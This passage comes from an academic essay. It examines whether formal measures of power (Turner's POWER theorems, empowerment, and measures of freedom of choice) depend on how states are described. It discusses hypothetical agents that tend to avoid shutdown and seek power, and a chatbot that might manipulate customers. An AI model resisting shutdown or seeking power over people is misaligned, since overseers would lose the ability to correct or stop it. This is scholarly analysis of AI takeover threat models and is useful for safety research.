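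Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two possible replies, and that each has a drawback. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland so that they go there. Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that such an agent would treat Dreamland much as it would treat a single shutdown state. If so, one can't conclude much about shutdown from the fact that it is represented as a single state in a model.

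Saying that agents would go to Dreamland means using a redrawn distribution, and saying that they would see through it means using a carried-over one. Thorstad is right that the number of states alone can't settle the matter, but I don't think the second reply's drawbacks are as serious as he suggests.

If the dream states share a reward and R1 and R2 don't, R1 still has a POWER of 2/3, compared with Dreamland's 1/2. This comparison assumes that goals distinguish more finely between things an agent can do while it is running than between ways of being shut down. That is plausible for many goals, but it doesn't follow from the routes between states.

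R1 can stay ahead even if the dream states have different rewards. Suppose a share w of each dream state's reward comes from its own random number, and the rest comes from a random number common to all of them. With k dream states, dreamland's POWER is then 1/2 + w(k − 1)/(2(k + 1)). With three dream states, it overtakes R1 only if w is more than 2/3. For any number of dream states, w has to be more than 1/3.

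Thorstad's other objection, that a count of permuted goals is little evidence about any particular agent, would lose its force if slightly different training could easily have given the agent permuted goals. The model doesn't represent training, so it can't show this. Splitting a state makes the objection stronger, because it adds permutations without changing any agent's goals. Suppose shutdown becomes three states that share one reward, while the other seven states keep independent rewards. This distribution has 120 permuted versions, one for each choice of three states out of ten to share a reward. A shutdown state has more POWER than R1 in 98 of them, the two tie in 21, and R1 has more in only one, the distribution the agent started with. By Turner and colleagues' definition, shutdown now has more POWER than R1 for "most" distributions, even though translating the goals changed neither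 POWER figure. To keep the old claim about "most", one has to permute the goals in the old model before translating them.

### A record of every action

Dreamland is an artificial example, but more natural lists of states can also cause trouble for POWER. Ofer, a commenter who discussed the theorems with Turner online, described a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the contents of the blog, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state.

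In the robot's house, suppose the workshop door never sticks and the robot has the same three buttons in every room: stay, use the door and use the hatch. In the cellar, none of them moves the robot. But if the state includes a log of every button the robot has pressed, each button leads to a new state in every room, even the cellar, because it adds an entry to the log. Each of those states leads to three more. The possible futures therefore branch in the same way from every state, so if every logged state has its own independent reward, every state has the same POWER.

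Turner objected that this takes infinitely many states, which the theorems don't cover. Ofer replied that a finite log would be enough. For example, suppose the log has room for two more entries and everything stops once it is full. The robot can choose between nine endings from any room, so if γ is close to 1, its POWER is 9/10 in both the hall and the cellar.

Turner accepted the calculation but denied that it undermines the old result. If the agent starts with independent rewards for the rooms and carries them over to the logged model, the rewards are no longer independent there. Each goal depends on the room and ignores the log, which is a very unusual property among goals over logged states. These goals favour the same actions as before, so they still tend to favour avoiding shutdown. The homomorphism rule gives the general reason. Ignoring an unlimited log projects the new model exactly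 onto the house, so the hall keeps its POWER of 3/4 and the cellar its 1/2 when γ is close to 1. (The list of states is now infinite, but the argument still works because the rewards are bounded and the agent discounts later ones.)

Goals drawn afresh over logged states are different, because for every sequence of buttons, such as "door, door, hatch", there is a goal that rewards that sequence and nothing else. Turner agreed that "most" of these goals favour no particular kind of action and concluded that there is no instrumental convergence among them. He still expected to find it among the goals people would want to give an agent, since those have much more structure.

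Ofer found it absurd that adding a log could make instrumental convergence disappear. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of final goals, and a log that nobody reads doesn't make survival less useful for the goals agents are likely to have. Ofer also denied that the log was a strange modelling choice. A security camera's recording might have the same effect, and a model that specifies the position of every atom might never reach the same state by two different routes. Turner distinguished the camera from the log, since an agent can't affect what a camera records after being destroyed, whereas the log is supposed to record the agent's choices even then.

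Ofer proposed weighting goals by how likely an agent is to have them, with simpler goals counting for more. Turner was happy to use such a distribution in POWER but doubted it would have the intended effect, because many simple goals refer to the log. Ofer answered that these are a tiny fraction of all the goals that refer to it.

Ofer accepted that POWER with independent rewards may match the ordinary idea of power in many small problems, such as grid mazes, and that it generally tracks an agent's ability to influence its environment where the agent can lose that ability. Turner accepted that POWER depends to some extent on modelling choices, though he later argued that an agent's architecture determines which states its model has.

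Turner's reply works for an agent that starts with a list of rooms and adds the log later. An agent whose first model already contains the log has no earlier goals to translate, so it needs another reason to think that goals rarely depend on the log. Ofer's weighting would provide one if simple goals tend not to depend on the log. In both cases, the hall counts as having more power than the cellar because of an assumption about which differences goals depend on.

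### Merging and splitting outcomes

Tarsney's relations don't depend on any one distribution over goals, so one might expect redescription to affect them less. If the agent merges two outcomes, it can add their probabilities in each lottery, but if it splits an outcome, it has to work out how each lottery divides the old probability between the new versions. The effects below follow from his definitions.

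| Relation | After merging outcomes | After splitting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Holds, but a strict lead can become a tie | Can fail |
| Interiority | Holds | Can fail |
| Permuted inclusion | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Permuted interiority | Can fail | Can fail |

Suppose we compare power by inclusion, and an agent in position P can bring about A, B or C with certainty, while an agent in Q can bring about only A or B. If B and C merge, both agents can bring about A or the merged outcome, so P and Q tie. Q can't move ahead, because P still offers every outcome that Q does.

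For interiority, suppose that from Q each of four outcomes has probability 1/4, while from P the agent can pick a favourite, which it gets with probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6. From P, the agent can make any outcome more or less likely than it is from Q. If two of the outcomes merge, the merged outcome has probability 1/2 from Q, and an agent in P can raise this to 2/3 or lower it to 1/3, so it can still shift the probabilities in any direction from Q's distribution.

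The permuted relations are less stable because they count outcomes without regard to which ones they are. If P offers a choice of A or B and Q offers a choice of C or D, they tie by permuted inclusion. If A and B merge, P offers one outcome and Q offers two, so Q is strictly ahead. If P instead starts with three outcomes, it is strictly ahead of Q, but merging those three into one puts Q ahead. Splitting can also reverse the relation, since splitting that one outcome back into three puts P ahead again.

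Permuted interiority can break in a similar way. Suppose P gives the agent a lot of control over the balance between A and B, and a little over everything else. Q gives it somewhat less control over the balance between C and D, and very little over everything else. P has more power by permuted interiority, because relabelling A and B as C and D makes Q's lotteries fit strictly inside P's. If A and B merge, most of the control in P disappears, and Q's lotteries no longer fit inside P's under any relabelling.

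Splitting outcomes can break the inclusion between a dead agent's lotteries and a living agent's. Tarsney's argument that a living agent can get a dead agent's lottery by doing nothing requires outcomes that don't record whether the agent is still there. If the new model distinguishes "the agent is gone" from "the agent is there and does nothing", the living agent can get the dead agent's lottery only by dying. Neither set of lotteries then contains the other, and an agent that cares about the difference might prefer either. Inclusion can fail in the same way for free information if the outcomes record whether the agent looked.

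Inclusion survives a split if the odds between the new versions are always the same. For example, suppose outcome A comes with a coin toss that the agent can't influence, and the new model has one version of A for heads and another for tails. Every lottery divides A's probability in half, so a set of lotteries that contained another still contains it. But interiority fails, because the agent can't shift probability from heads to tails and so no longer has room in every direction. This weakens Tarsney's guarantee. A random agent is still more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, but no longer certain to, since it might care only about the coin.

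Inclusion that holds in a detailed description therefore also holds in a coarser one, but the reverse is not generally true. Showing that survival beats death in this sense under any adequate description would require checking it in the most detailed description that a goal could depend on. Few positions are likely to pass this check, because in enough detail almost every action leaves some trace that no other action would have left.

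## Do the agent's inputs and outputs fix one correct description?

The POWER of shutdown depends on how many shutdown states the model contains, and so far the modeler has chosen that number. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, once accepted the criticism that modelers can list the states as they like, but later argued that an agent's inputs and outputs, together with how the world works, determine its MDP.

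### One game-over screen or five googolplex

Turner starts from how people train agents. A trained policy takes in observations and outputs actions, and its builders choose how both are encoded. The observations might be camera images or the screens of a video game, and the actions might be the numbers 1 to 10, sent to a set of motors or to the computer running the game. These two encodings make up the agent's interface. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, then each observation works as a state, and the world determines the transition probabilities. The builders have then specified a rewardless MDP without explicitly listing its states.

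Turner's example is Pac-Man with a ghost about to catch the player. A critic might say that "game over" is really 5 googolplex (5 × 10^(10^100)) different states that happen to look the same to us. Turner agrees that optimal policies would then tend to walk into the ghost, since that would give them so many endings to choose from. But the critic's claim is about the agent's inputs, and it is false because the agent doesn't receive 5 googolplex different game-over screens. Checking this requires only the two encodings and the rules of the game, not training or running an agent.

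The same reasoning applies to the idle machine with three coloured lights. If an agent has a colour sensor and can change the light, it has three shutdown states, with a POWER of 3/4 when each has its own random reward. Without the sensor, it has one shutdown state, with a POWER of 1/2. R1's POWER is 2/3, so whether shutdown has more POWER than R1 depends on the agent's wiring, which anyone can inspect.

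### Choosing the interface

Adam Shimi, a researcher who discussed the argument with Turner online, agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasons for it. He said that the world determines the rest once someone has chosen an interface, but that the choice of interface is subjective. One could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, the red ghost, and "live happily ever after". Going right would then lead to one ending and going left to another, so going right would no longer seek power.

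Shimi thought a trade-off limits the choice of encoding in practice. Builders want few enough states and actions to make the model easy to use, but enough for the agent to perform well. This rules out both his three-state Pac-Man, in which the agent would perform poorly, and Ofer's log of every action, which is too complex. He doubted that there is one true encoding, but he expected the reasonable ones to be similar enough to give the same conclusions about power-seeking.

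Turner answered that the agent's architecture determines its interface, and that which architecture people use is an empirical question. He didn't claim that one architecture is right for every task. To predict whether the agents people build will seek power, one takes the dynamics of the world, considers the interfaces builders might supply, works out which goals are likely with each, and applies the theorems. The prediction may be uncertain, but no step depends on personal preference. He thought it plausible, but didn't claim, that the choice of interface makes little difference in practice.

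This works as an answer about prediction, but it doesn't make POWER ontology-neutral, because the ranking depends on the agent's body. Two robots with different sensors could stand in the same room, know the same facts about the building, and still rank shutdown and R1 differently by POWER.

The interface may also leave out what people mean by power. Ofer gave the example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far. If that text includes any messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window, each message leads to a new state, as with the action log, and every state has the same POWER if rewards are independent. Turner agreed but saw no problem, since he thought no goal was convergent in that setting. Ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot could manipulate the customer and gain control over resources. Turner replied that Ofer had switched from a model of the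 text to a model of the wider world.

Turner's reply is consistent, but the MDP given by the chatbot's interface is made of strings and doesn't include money or control over people. To ask whether the chatbot is gaining power in Bostrom's sense, we need a description of the customer and the bank, which the chatbot's inputs and outputs don't supply.

### Learning behind a fixed interface

Turner noted that by "model" he meant the dynamics of the environment, not the world model inside an agent, which its goals might be about. Ontology change happens in that inner model. De Blanc separates the two explicitly, since he considers only models that share the agent's fixed interface. In the corridor, both models have the same two moves and three readings, and only the hidden part between them changes. The table of movements for each action grows from four rows and columns to five, and the table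 of readings at each location gains a column. De Blanc leaves to others the problem of what an agent should do when someone replaces its sensors or motors.

The corridor doesn't meet Turner's condition, because an agent that sees neither end and moves right may or may not see the right end next, depending on its earlier moves. So the three readings are not the states of an MDP. Turner thought his point also held for worlds the agent can see only in part, and it does hold for the readings, because the real corridor and the agent's sensors determine how likely each sequence of readings is after each sequence of moves.

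But many different sets of hidden states produce the same sequences. Suppose the five-location corridor has a lamp that switches on or off whenever the agent presses left, and no sensor can detect it. A model that includes the lamp has ten states and makes exactly the same predictions as the five-state model. Experience can show the agent that a four-location model is wrong, but it can't give the agent a reason to prefer five states over ten. An agent with goals about hidden states therefore still has to choose between descriptions, even if its interface never changes.

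### Reading a world model off behaviour

An agent's behaviour might settle this choice, since an agent that succeeds at many different goals must be sensitive to how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can reconstruct a model of the environment from the policy of any sufficiently general agent, without looking inside the agent.

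The environment is a rewardless MDP with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to be in one of a given set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Larger goals chain simple goals into a sequence or join several sequences with "or", and the *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

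The method offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the hatch is nailed shut, so that the robot with the sticking door can always get back to where it was. Its goal is either to press "stay" first and then get through the door on at most 80 of the next hundred tries, or to press "hatch" first and then get through on more than 80. Neither opening move changes anything in the house, so the robot's choice shows only which result is more likely. A good robot will press "hatch", because the door opens nine times in ten. As the threshold rises, the robot will switch to "stay" at around 90, which reveals the probability that the door opens.

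If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, with a failure rate of 0.1, this is about 0.045 at a depth of 101 and about 0.0045 at a depth of 10,001. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover even part of the probabilities from an agent that needs to succeed only at the very next step. They also tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals.

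The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with only a partial view would have to learn about hidden variables. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to earlier states, which excludes any world with a permanent shutdown state. The power-seeking theorems' conclusions about survival come from such worlds.

A policy may also fail to pick out one ontology because the questioner has to supply the list of states in order to state the goals. If the goals concern only rooms, the questioner gets a model of rooms. If they also concern whether the hall lamp is on, and the same robot is competent at goals of that kind, the questioner gets a finer model. Both models are correct. Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the environment's actual dynamics, not the subjective model that the agent uses to choose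 its actions. They also describe a variant that recovers the subjective model by assuming that the agent does well according to its own model, but the questioner would still have to phrase the goals in that model's terms.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the assumption that the agent sees everything and allowed agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which he admits is counterintuitive. He explains that the goals are about the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. For the goals in his proof, an optimal agent can move at random after its first action, so it only has to choose the better of the two bets.

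If the goals are about observations instead, Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, every state looks the same and the agent doesn't need to know anything about the world. He leaves open which transitions one could still recover. The hidden states therefore came from the goals set for the agent. An agent with goals only about its own observations needn't have any particular view of what produces them.

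### Measuring power at the interface

One could also give up on hidden states and define power in terms of the interface. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv did this in 2005 with a measure they called *empowerment*. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their formula for a horizon of n steps:

empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, and Oₙ is the observation that follows them. I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the observation reveals about which actions the agent took. This depends on how often the agent uses each sequence of actions, so the formula takes the maximum over all probability distributions p over sequences. Empowerment is therefore the most information the agent could send to its own sensors through its actions. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge and colleagues describe it as a combined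 measure of how much an agent influences the world and how much of that influence it can perceive.

If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about after exactly n steps. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a short proof of the equivalent formula for states. If there are K possible outcomes, seeing which one occurred can't convey more than log₂ K bits. The agent can reach this limit by picking one action sequence for each outcome and using the sequences equally often.

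The robot in the hall can get to three rooms in one step, so its empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if the door never stuck. The sticking door reduces this to about 1.43 bits, because a robot still in the hall can't tell whether it stayed or pulled. In the cellar its empowerment is zero. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) also finds, in a different three-state world, that a state the agent can't leave has zero empowerment at every horizon, which makes it a "dead" state. Empowerment also seems to track something people care about. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

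The formula for empowerment contains no hidden states or reward distribution. Renaming the observations doesn't change empowerment, because mutual information depends only on probabilities. Adding buttons that duplicate an existing one doesn't change it either, because they don't raise the maximum. Most importantly, for a fixed interface and horizon, two models that predict the same readings after the same actions have the same empowerment, even if their hidden states differ. The five-location corridor and its ten-state version with the lamp therefore agree exactly. Empowerment doesn't require a choice of reward distribution, whereas POWER agreed under two descriptions only after someone had chosen which distribution to translate.

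### The corridor in bits

Every move in the corridor has a predictable result, so one can find the agent's empowerment by counting the readings it can bring about. The table gives the values in bits for an agent that knows where it starts.

| Steps ahead | Four locations: an end | Four locations: a middle | Five locations: an end | Five locations: next to an end | Five locations: the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
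| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 4 or more | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

At a long horizon, the agent can bring about all three readings from anywhere in either corridor, so both models give log₂ 3 and the agent's discovery about the corridor makes no difference. The two models give different values if one counts modelled locations instead. The agent can reach every location, so the four-location model gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the five-location model gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Adding the undetectable lamp to the five-location model raises its value to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

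*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures empowerment at the agent's sensors, while *The Geometry of Empowerment* measures it over states. Only the sensor version is neutral in the way just described, because the state version rises whenever someone splits a state into parts the agent can choose between, as with the shutdown state.

Where the agent has the most control also depends on how many steps ahead empowerment is measured, and nothing in the agent's interface determines which horizon to use. In the five-location corridor, the centre has the lowest empowerment one step ahead, because the agent will see neither end whichever way it moves. Two steps ahead, the centre has the highest empowerment, and four steps ahead, all five locations tie.

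Empowerment also depends on the resolution of the agent's sensors. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* treats it as a property of the interface, given a horizon and a convention about resolution. If an agent can set the temperature of a room precisely, a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree gives it ten times as many readings as one that shows whole degrees, which adds about 3.3 bits of empowerment. So the question of how finely to divide the world becomes a question of how finely to read the sensors. Turner's argument can answer it for a particular machine, since the hardware fixes the number of readings a digital sensor can send. But a thermometer with a different resolution would change the agent's empowerment even if its control over the room stayed the same.

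### Turner and colleagues' case against empowerment

Turner and colleagues compared POWER with empowerment in an appendix and preferred POWER. They objected that the choice of horizon for empowerment is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. Letting the horizon go to infinity doesn't always help, because empowerment may not converge. For example, a commuter who starts at home, has to be there every other day, and can otherwise choose between two offices has 1 bit of empowerment at odd horizons and 0 at even ones.

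Their other objection is that empowerment depends only on where the agent can end up, not on what it can do on the way. Suppose a traveller will stay at one of two inns tonight and settle in one of two towns tomorrow. If each inn is on a road to a different town, choosing an inn also decides the town. If there is a crossroads after the inns, the traveller can reach either town from either inn. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both cases, although the crossroads gives the traveller more control. POWER can distinguish the cases, because some goals reward a particular inn and a particular town.

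Turner and colleagues suggest one could repair empowerment by measuring how much the agent's actions influence its whole path. The traveller would then have 1 bit with separate roads and 2 bits with a crossroads. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a similar measure of a person's influence, in which the person can also react to what they see along the way. The value of this measure over T steps can't exceed T times the base-2 logarithm of the number of available actions.

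By this measure, an agent that starts at the left end of the four-location corridor and makes three moves has 3 bits, because all eight sequences of moves produce different readings. In the five-location corridor it has log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, because moving right three times looks the same as moving right twice and then left. The difference reflects a real fact about the corridor, so it isn't an objection to the measure. But if the agent's observations include a record of its actions, no two sequences of moves look the same, wherever the agent starts. All situations then have the maximum value, as they did for POWER with the action log.

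### What it costs to retreat to observations

De Blanc's objection that observations are only a proxy for what people want applies to empowerment too. Suppose the cellar has a television with a thousand channels, and the robot can use the remote control and see the screen through its camera. Its empowerment in the cellar is then about 10 bits. In the hall, where it can get to the rest of the house, it might have only 1.58 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment would go down to the cellar and have little reason to come back up, even if it could. Empowerment is neutral between models of the world because it leaves out everything that doesn't show up in the sensor readings.

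An agent might instead keep its final goals but define them in terms of its inputs and outputs, so that no change of ontology could affect them. Goals about single observations are usually not enough, because the agent sees only part of the world at a time. It would need goals about its full history of observations and actions.

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, pointed out that any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of a goal. Any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes given its history, and 0 otherwise. Shah's examples were a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a rule generated at random for every possible history.

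Turner found no instrumental convergence among "most" goals over logged states. He explained that a goal that can refer to past actions can easily reward any sequence of them, while goals about the state of the world alone are more restrictive. He challenged Ofer to write a reward function over the states of Pac-Man for which a far-sighted optimal player would begin by circling the level anticlockwise. Such functions exist, but they seem much harder to specify.

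The convergence disappears because the histories include the agent's actions. In the action-log example, where the door never sticks, two more button presses led to nine endings from any room, so the hall and the cellar tied. They also tie under two-step histories of observations and actions. If the goals are only about which rooms the robot sees, there are six possible sequences from the hall and one from the cellar. If each sequence has its own random reward between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 6/7 from the hall and 1/2 from the cellar, so the hall is better again.

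This result uses no hidden states, so it holds however the robot's model of the house changes. But it depends on what the robot can sense. If the robot also senses which button it has just pressed, nine sequences of observations are possible from each of the two rooms, and the hall's advantage disappears. The cellar is also no longer "dead", because its empowerment rises from zero to 1.58 bits, though the robot still can't leave.

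## Can options be counted before deciding which differences matter?

Once the robot could sense which button it had pressed, more differences counted, so the cellar offered as many different futures as the hall even though the rooms had not changed. Economists met this difficulty in a simpler setting when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They asked which of two *menus* offers a person more freedom, where a menu is a set of options from which the person will pick one.

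### A train, a blue car and a red car

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
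- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, and menus that tied before still tie.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three orders menus by their number of options. Suppose the options are ways to travel. A train alone ties with a blue car alone, so by independence, a train and a red car tie with a blue car and a red car. Swapping one option at a time like this can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size without changing how much freedom it offers. Strict monotonicity ranks a train and a blue car above a blue car alone, and by independence they stay ahead when a red car, or anything else, is added to both menus, so a menu with one more option always offers more freedom.

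Pattanaik and Xu called this principle naive. Van Hees (2004) reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem and suggested giving up independence. A red car is almost the same as a blue car but very different from a train, so it seems to add more to a menu with only a train than to one with only a blue car.

POWER also reduces to counting options when each option has its own independent reward. But if the agent ignores colour, the two cars have the same reward. The better of a train and a red car still has an average reward of 2/3, but the better of a blue car and a red car averages only 1/2, so the independence axiom fails. If the agent's rewards for the two cars differed slightly, POWER would satisfy strict monotonicity but still violate independence.

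### Degrees of difference

An obvious fix is to sort similar options into groups and count the groups. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, describe a version that counts the fewest groups the options can be sorted into so that all members of each group are similar to each other. Two cars then count as one option, and a car and a train count as two. But as van Hees points out, a blue train and a red bus also count as two, the same as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

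The method also needs someone to say which options are similar. Bossert and colleagues think any measure of diversity requires this, and suggest that objective judgement or social norms can settle it. That may work for political parties, because we can compare them on tax or education. An agent that has just replaced its ontology has no established norms about which of its new states are alike.

Van Hees offers another repair, which weakens independence by taking into account how far a new option is from each menu. One natural measure is the distance to the nearest option already on the menu. If two menus tie, adding the same option to both favours the menu that is further from that option. If one menu is already ahead, it stays ahead as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu.

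This leads to a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks. The one-week and four-week holidays tie when each is the only option on its menu. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so adding the three-week holiday to both menus puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}. Two weeks is one week from the nearest option on each of these menus, so adding the two-week holiday keeps the first menu ahead, and {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. Adding the two-week holiday before the three-week one puts {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3} by the same reasoning. Van Hees derives similar contradictions, some from slightly different axioms, for the distance to the furthest option, the average distance and several combinations.

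Distances between pairs of options can also leave out something that matters. In *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe give an example with strings of zeros and ones, which can be read as flats. Two lists each include a flat with no extras, one with a balcony and a garage, and one with a balcony and a garden. The first list also has a flat with a balcony and a lift, and the second has one with a garden and a garage. Any two flats on the same list differ in exactly two features, so the distances are the same for both lists. But only the first list offers a lift, and Nehring and Puppe judge it more diverse.

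### Adding up features

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, measure diversity by features. Each relevant feature f has a weight λ(f), and the diversity of a set S is

v(S) = sum of λ(f) over every feature f that at least one member of S has.

Each feature counts once, no matter how many members have it, so an exact duplicate adds nothing and an object that shares many features with the others adds little.

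Their example uses whales, rhinos and sharks. If only being a mammal and being a fish matter, each with a weight of 1, a whale and a rhino have a diversity of 1, and a whale and a shark have a diversity of 2. If living in the ocean and living on land also matter, each with a weight of 2, the whale and the rhino have a diversity of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the whale and the shark have 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Adding the habitats reverses which pair is more diverse, although the animals are the same.

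Counting options is a special case of this formula in which each option has one feature, with a weight of 1, that it shares with no other option. So a person who simply counts has already judged that all differences between options matter equally. Van Hees reaches a parallel result with distances. The counting rule meets his weakened axioms only if all options are equally far apart.

If the features and their weights stay fixed, splitting an option into several does not change the measured diversity. A machine whose idle light can be red, green or blue has the same diversity of shutdown states as one whose light has a single colour, if colour has no weight. But a new ontology usually brings new features, and an agent that learns what colour is must give it a weight, even if that weight is zero.

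Nehring and Puppe think that relevant features should form a pattern, which narrows the choice of features but doesn't settle it. If animals differ in weight, for example, the relevant features might include ranges such as "between 3 and 5 kilograms" but not "weighs an odd number of grams". Ten objects have 1,023 possible features if a feature is identified with the set of objects that have it, so this restriction greatly reduces the number of judgements needed. But it assumes that weight is the right way to order the animals, and someone who ordered them by the depth at which they live would get different ranges. Nehring and Puppe's formal definition refers to the features "deemed relevant in the specific context", and their model takes these as given.

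### Freedom as physical extent

The philosopher Ian Carter tried to do without such a judgement. *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with him, describes his *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) as the first book-length treatment of the problems that arise if freedom comes in degrees. Carter's measure is empirical and depends on how much a person can physically do, not on how valuable any of it is. A second identical car adds to its owner's freedom, but only slightly. Carter denies that diversity matters to freedom in its own right, whereas van Hees assumes that it does.

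The dispute is clearest when the physical quantities are equal. Suppose a sailor who can visit one sandy island gains access to a second island of the same size. Most people would say that this adds more to the sailor's freedom if the second island has a volcano than if it is just as sandy as the first. The sailor can move around as much in either case, so the volcano seems to add more freedom because the difference between sand and a volcano is more significant than the difference between two beaches. Significance is a matter of value, which an empirical measure is supposed to leave out.

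Carter's side can answer that the volcano makes the sailor's freedom more valuable without making it greater. Van Hees similarly holds that preferences affect the value of freedom but not what freedom is. This seems coherent, but it leaves out part of what people wanted from a measure of options, because an agent that wants to keep its options open has little use for a large number of beaches. The measure also depends on the agent's physical theory, as Tegmark's goals did.

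### Letting preferences draw the distinctions

One can find out which differences matter to a particular agent instead of deciding which ones matter. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) starts from a person's preferences between menus. A person has a *preference for flexibility* if they consider every menu at least as good as any part of it. Such a person may also prefer two menus combined to either one alone, which makes sense if they don't yet know what they will want.

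Kreps showed that one can describe such a person as someone who expects one of several future tastes, or *subjective states*, and will pick the best option for whichever taste they turn out to have. In its usual form, the value of a menu M is

V(M) = sum over states s of p(s) × (the highest value u(x, s) of any option x in M).

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(x, s) is how much the person would value option x in that state. POWER has the same form, since it averages the best attainable value over possible goals. But a theorist chooses the distribution of goals for POWER, while the states in this formula come from the person's own preferences.

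Suppose a traveller must decide today which vehicles to have available tomorrow. They will either have furniture to move, which makes any car worth 1 and a train 0, or want to read on the way, which makes a train worth 1 and any car 0. If both are equally likely, having only a red car available has an expected value of 1/2. Adding a blue car leaves the value at 1/2, while adding a train instead raises it to 1. Colour makes no difference because the traveller will never have a reason to prefer one car to the other. An observer can learn this from the fact that the traveller wouldn't give up anything to add a blue car when a red one is already available.

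In Kreps's model, however, different subjective states can explain the same preferences. Suppose someone choosing between menus of lemon, mint and cherry ice cream always prefers more flavours to fewer and is indifferent between menus with the same number. Perhaps tomorrow they will want only one flavour, worth 1, with each flavour equally likely. Menus of one, two and three flavours are then worth 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Or perhaps they will have a favourite worth 1, a second choice worth 1/2 and a last choice worth 0, with all six orders equally likely. The menus are then worth 1/2, 5/6 and 1. Both explanations rank the menus in the same order.

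Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this by allowing menus to include lotteries. Suppose the ice-cream eater can have lemon or a coin toss between mint and cherry. If they will want only one flavour, this menu is worth 2/3, the same as lemon and mint. If they will rank all three, it is worth 3/4, while lemon and mint are worth 5/6. Indifference between the two menus therefore rules out the second explanation, and a preference for lemon and mint rules out the first.

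Dekel and colleagues (2001) proved that the set of possible future preferences is essentially unique if each is an *expected-utility preference*, meaning that the agent values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. An earlier working paper, *A Unique Subjective State Space for Unforeseen Contingencies*, reports that the set is still minimal without this restriction. The 2001 model also covers people who sometimes prefer fewer options, such as a dieter who wants ice cream off the menu.

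### One agent's options and another's

On this approach, two options differ for an agent if it would value them differently in at least one of its subjective states. Suppose the robot splits shutdown into three coloured lights but never prefers a menu because it has another light on it. The lights are then a single option for the robot, however many of them a modeller lists. This holds only because the robot's preferences ignore the lights, and the approach doesn't explain why an agent should ignore them.

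Another agent may care about different distinctions. A painter might pay extra to have both a red car and a blue one, while the traveller would not. Neither is mistaken, but they disagree about which menu offers more. Preferences therefore can't provide a single ranking of menus that suits both, just as Tarsney found no complete ranking of positions that suits every distribution of goals. If both have a preference for flexibility, however, they agree that a menu never ranks below a subset of itself.

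The amounts are also hard to compare. Sadowski (2013) notes that, when all of the uncertainty is subjective, preferences between menus don't separate beliefs from tastes. The traveller above has an even chance of moving furniture and values a car at 1 on that day. They would have the same preferences between menus if the chance were 1/4 and a car were worth 2, with a 3/4 chance of reading and a train worth 2/3. Probability times value is 1/2 in every case, and only this product affects the value of a menu. So an observer can't tell whether the traveller expects to need a car often or to need one badly.

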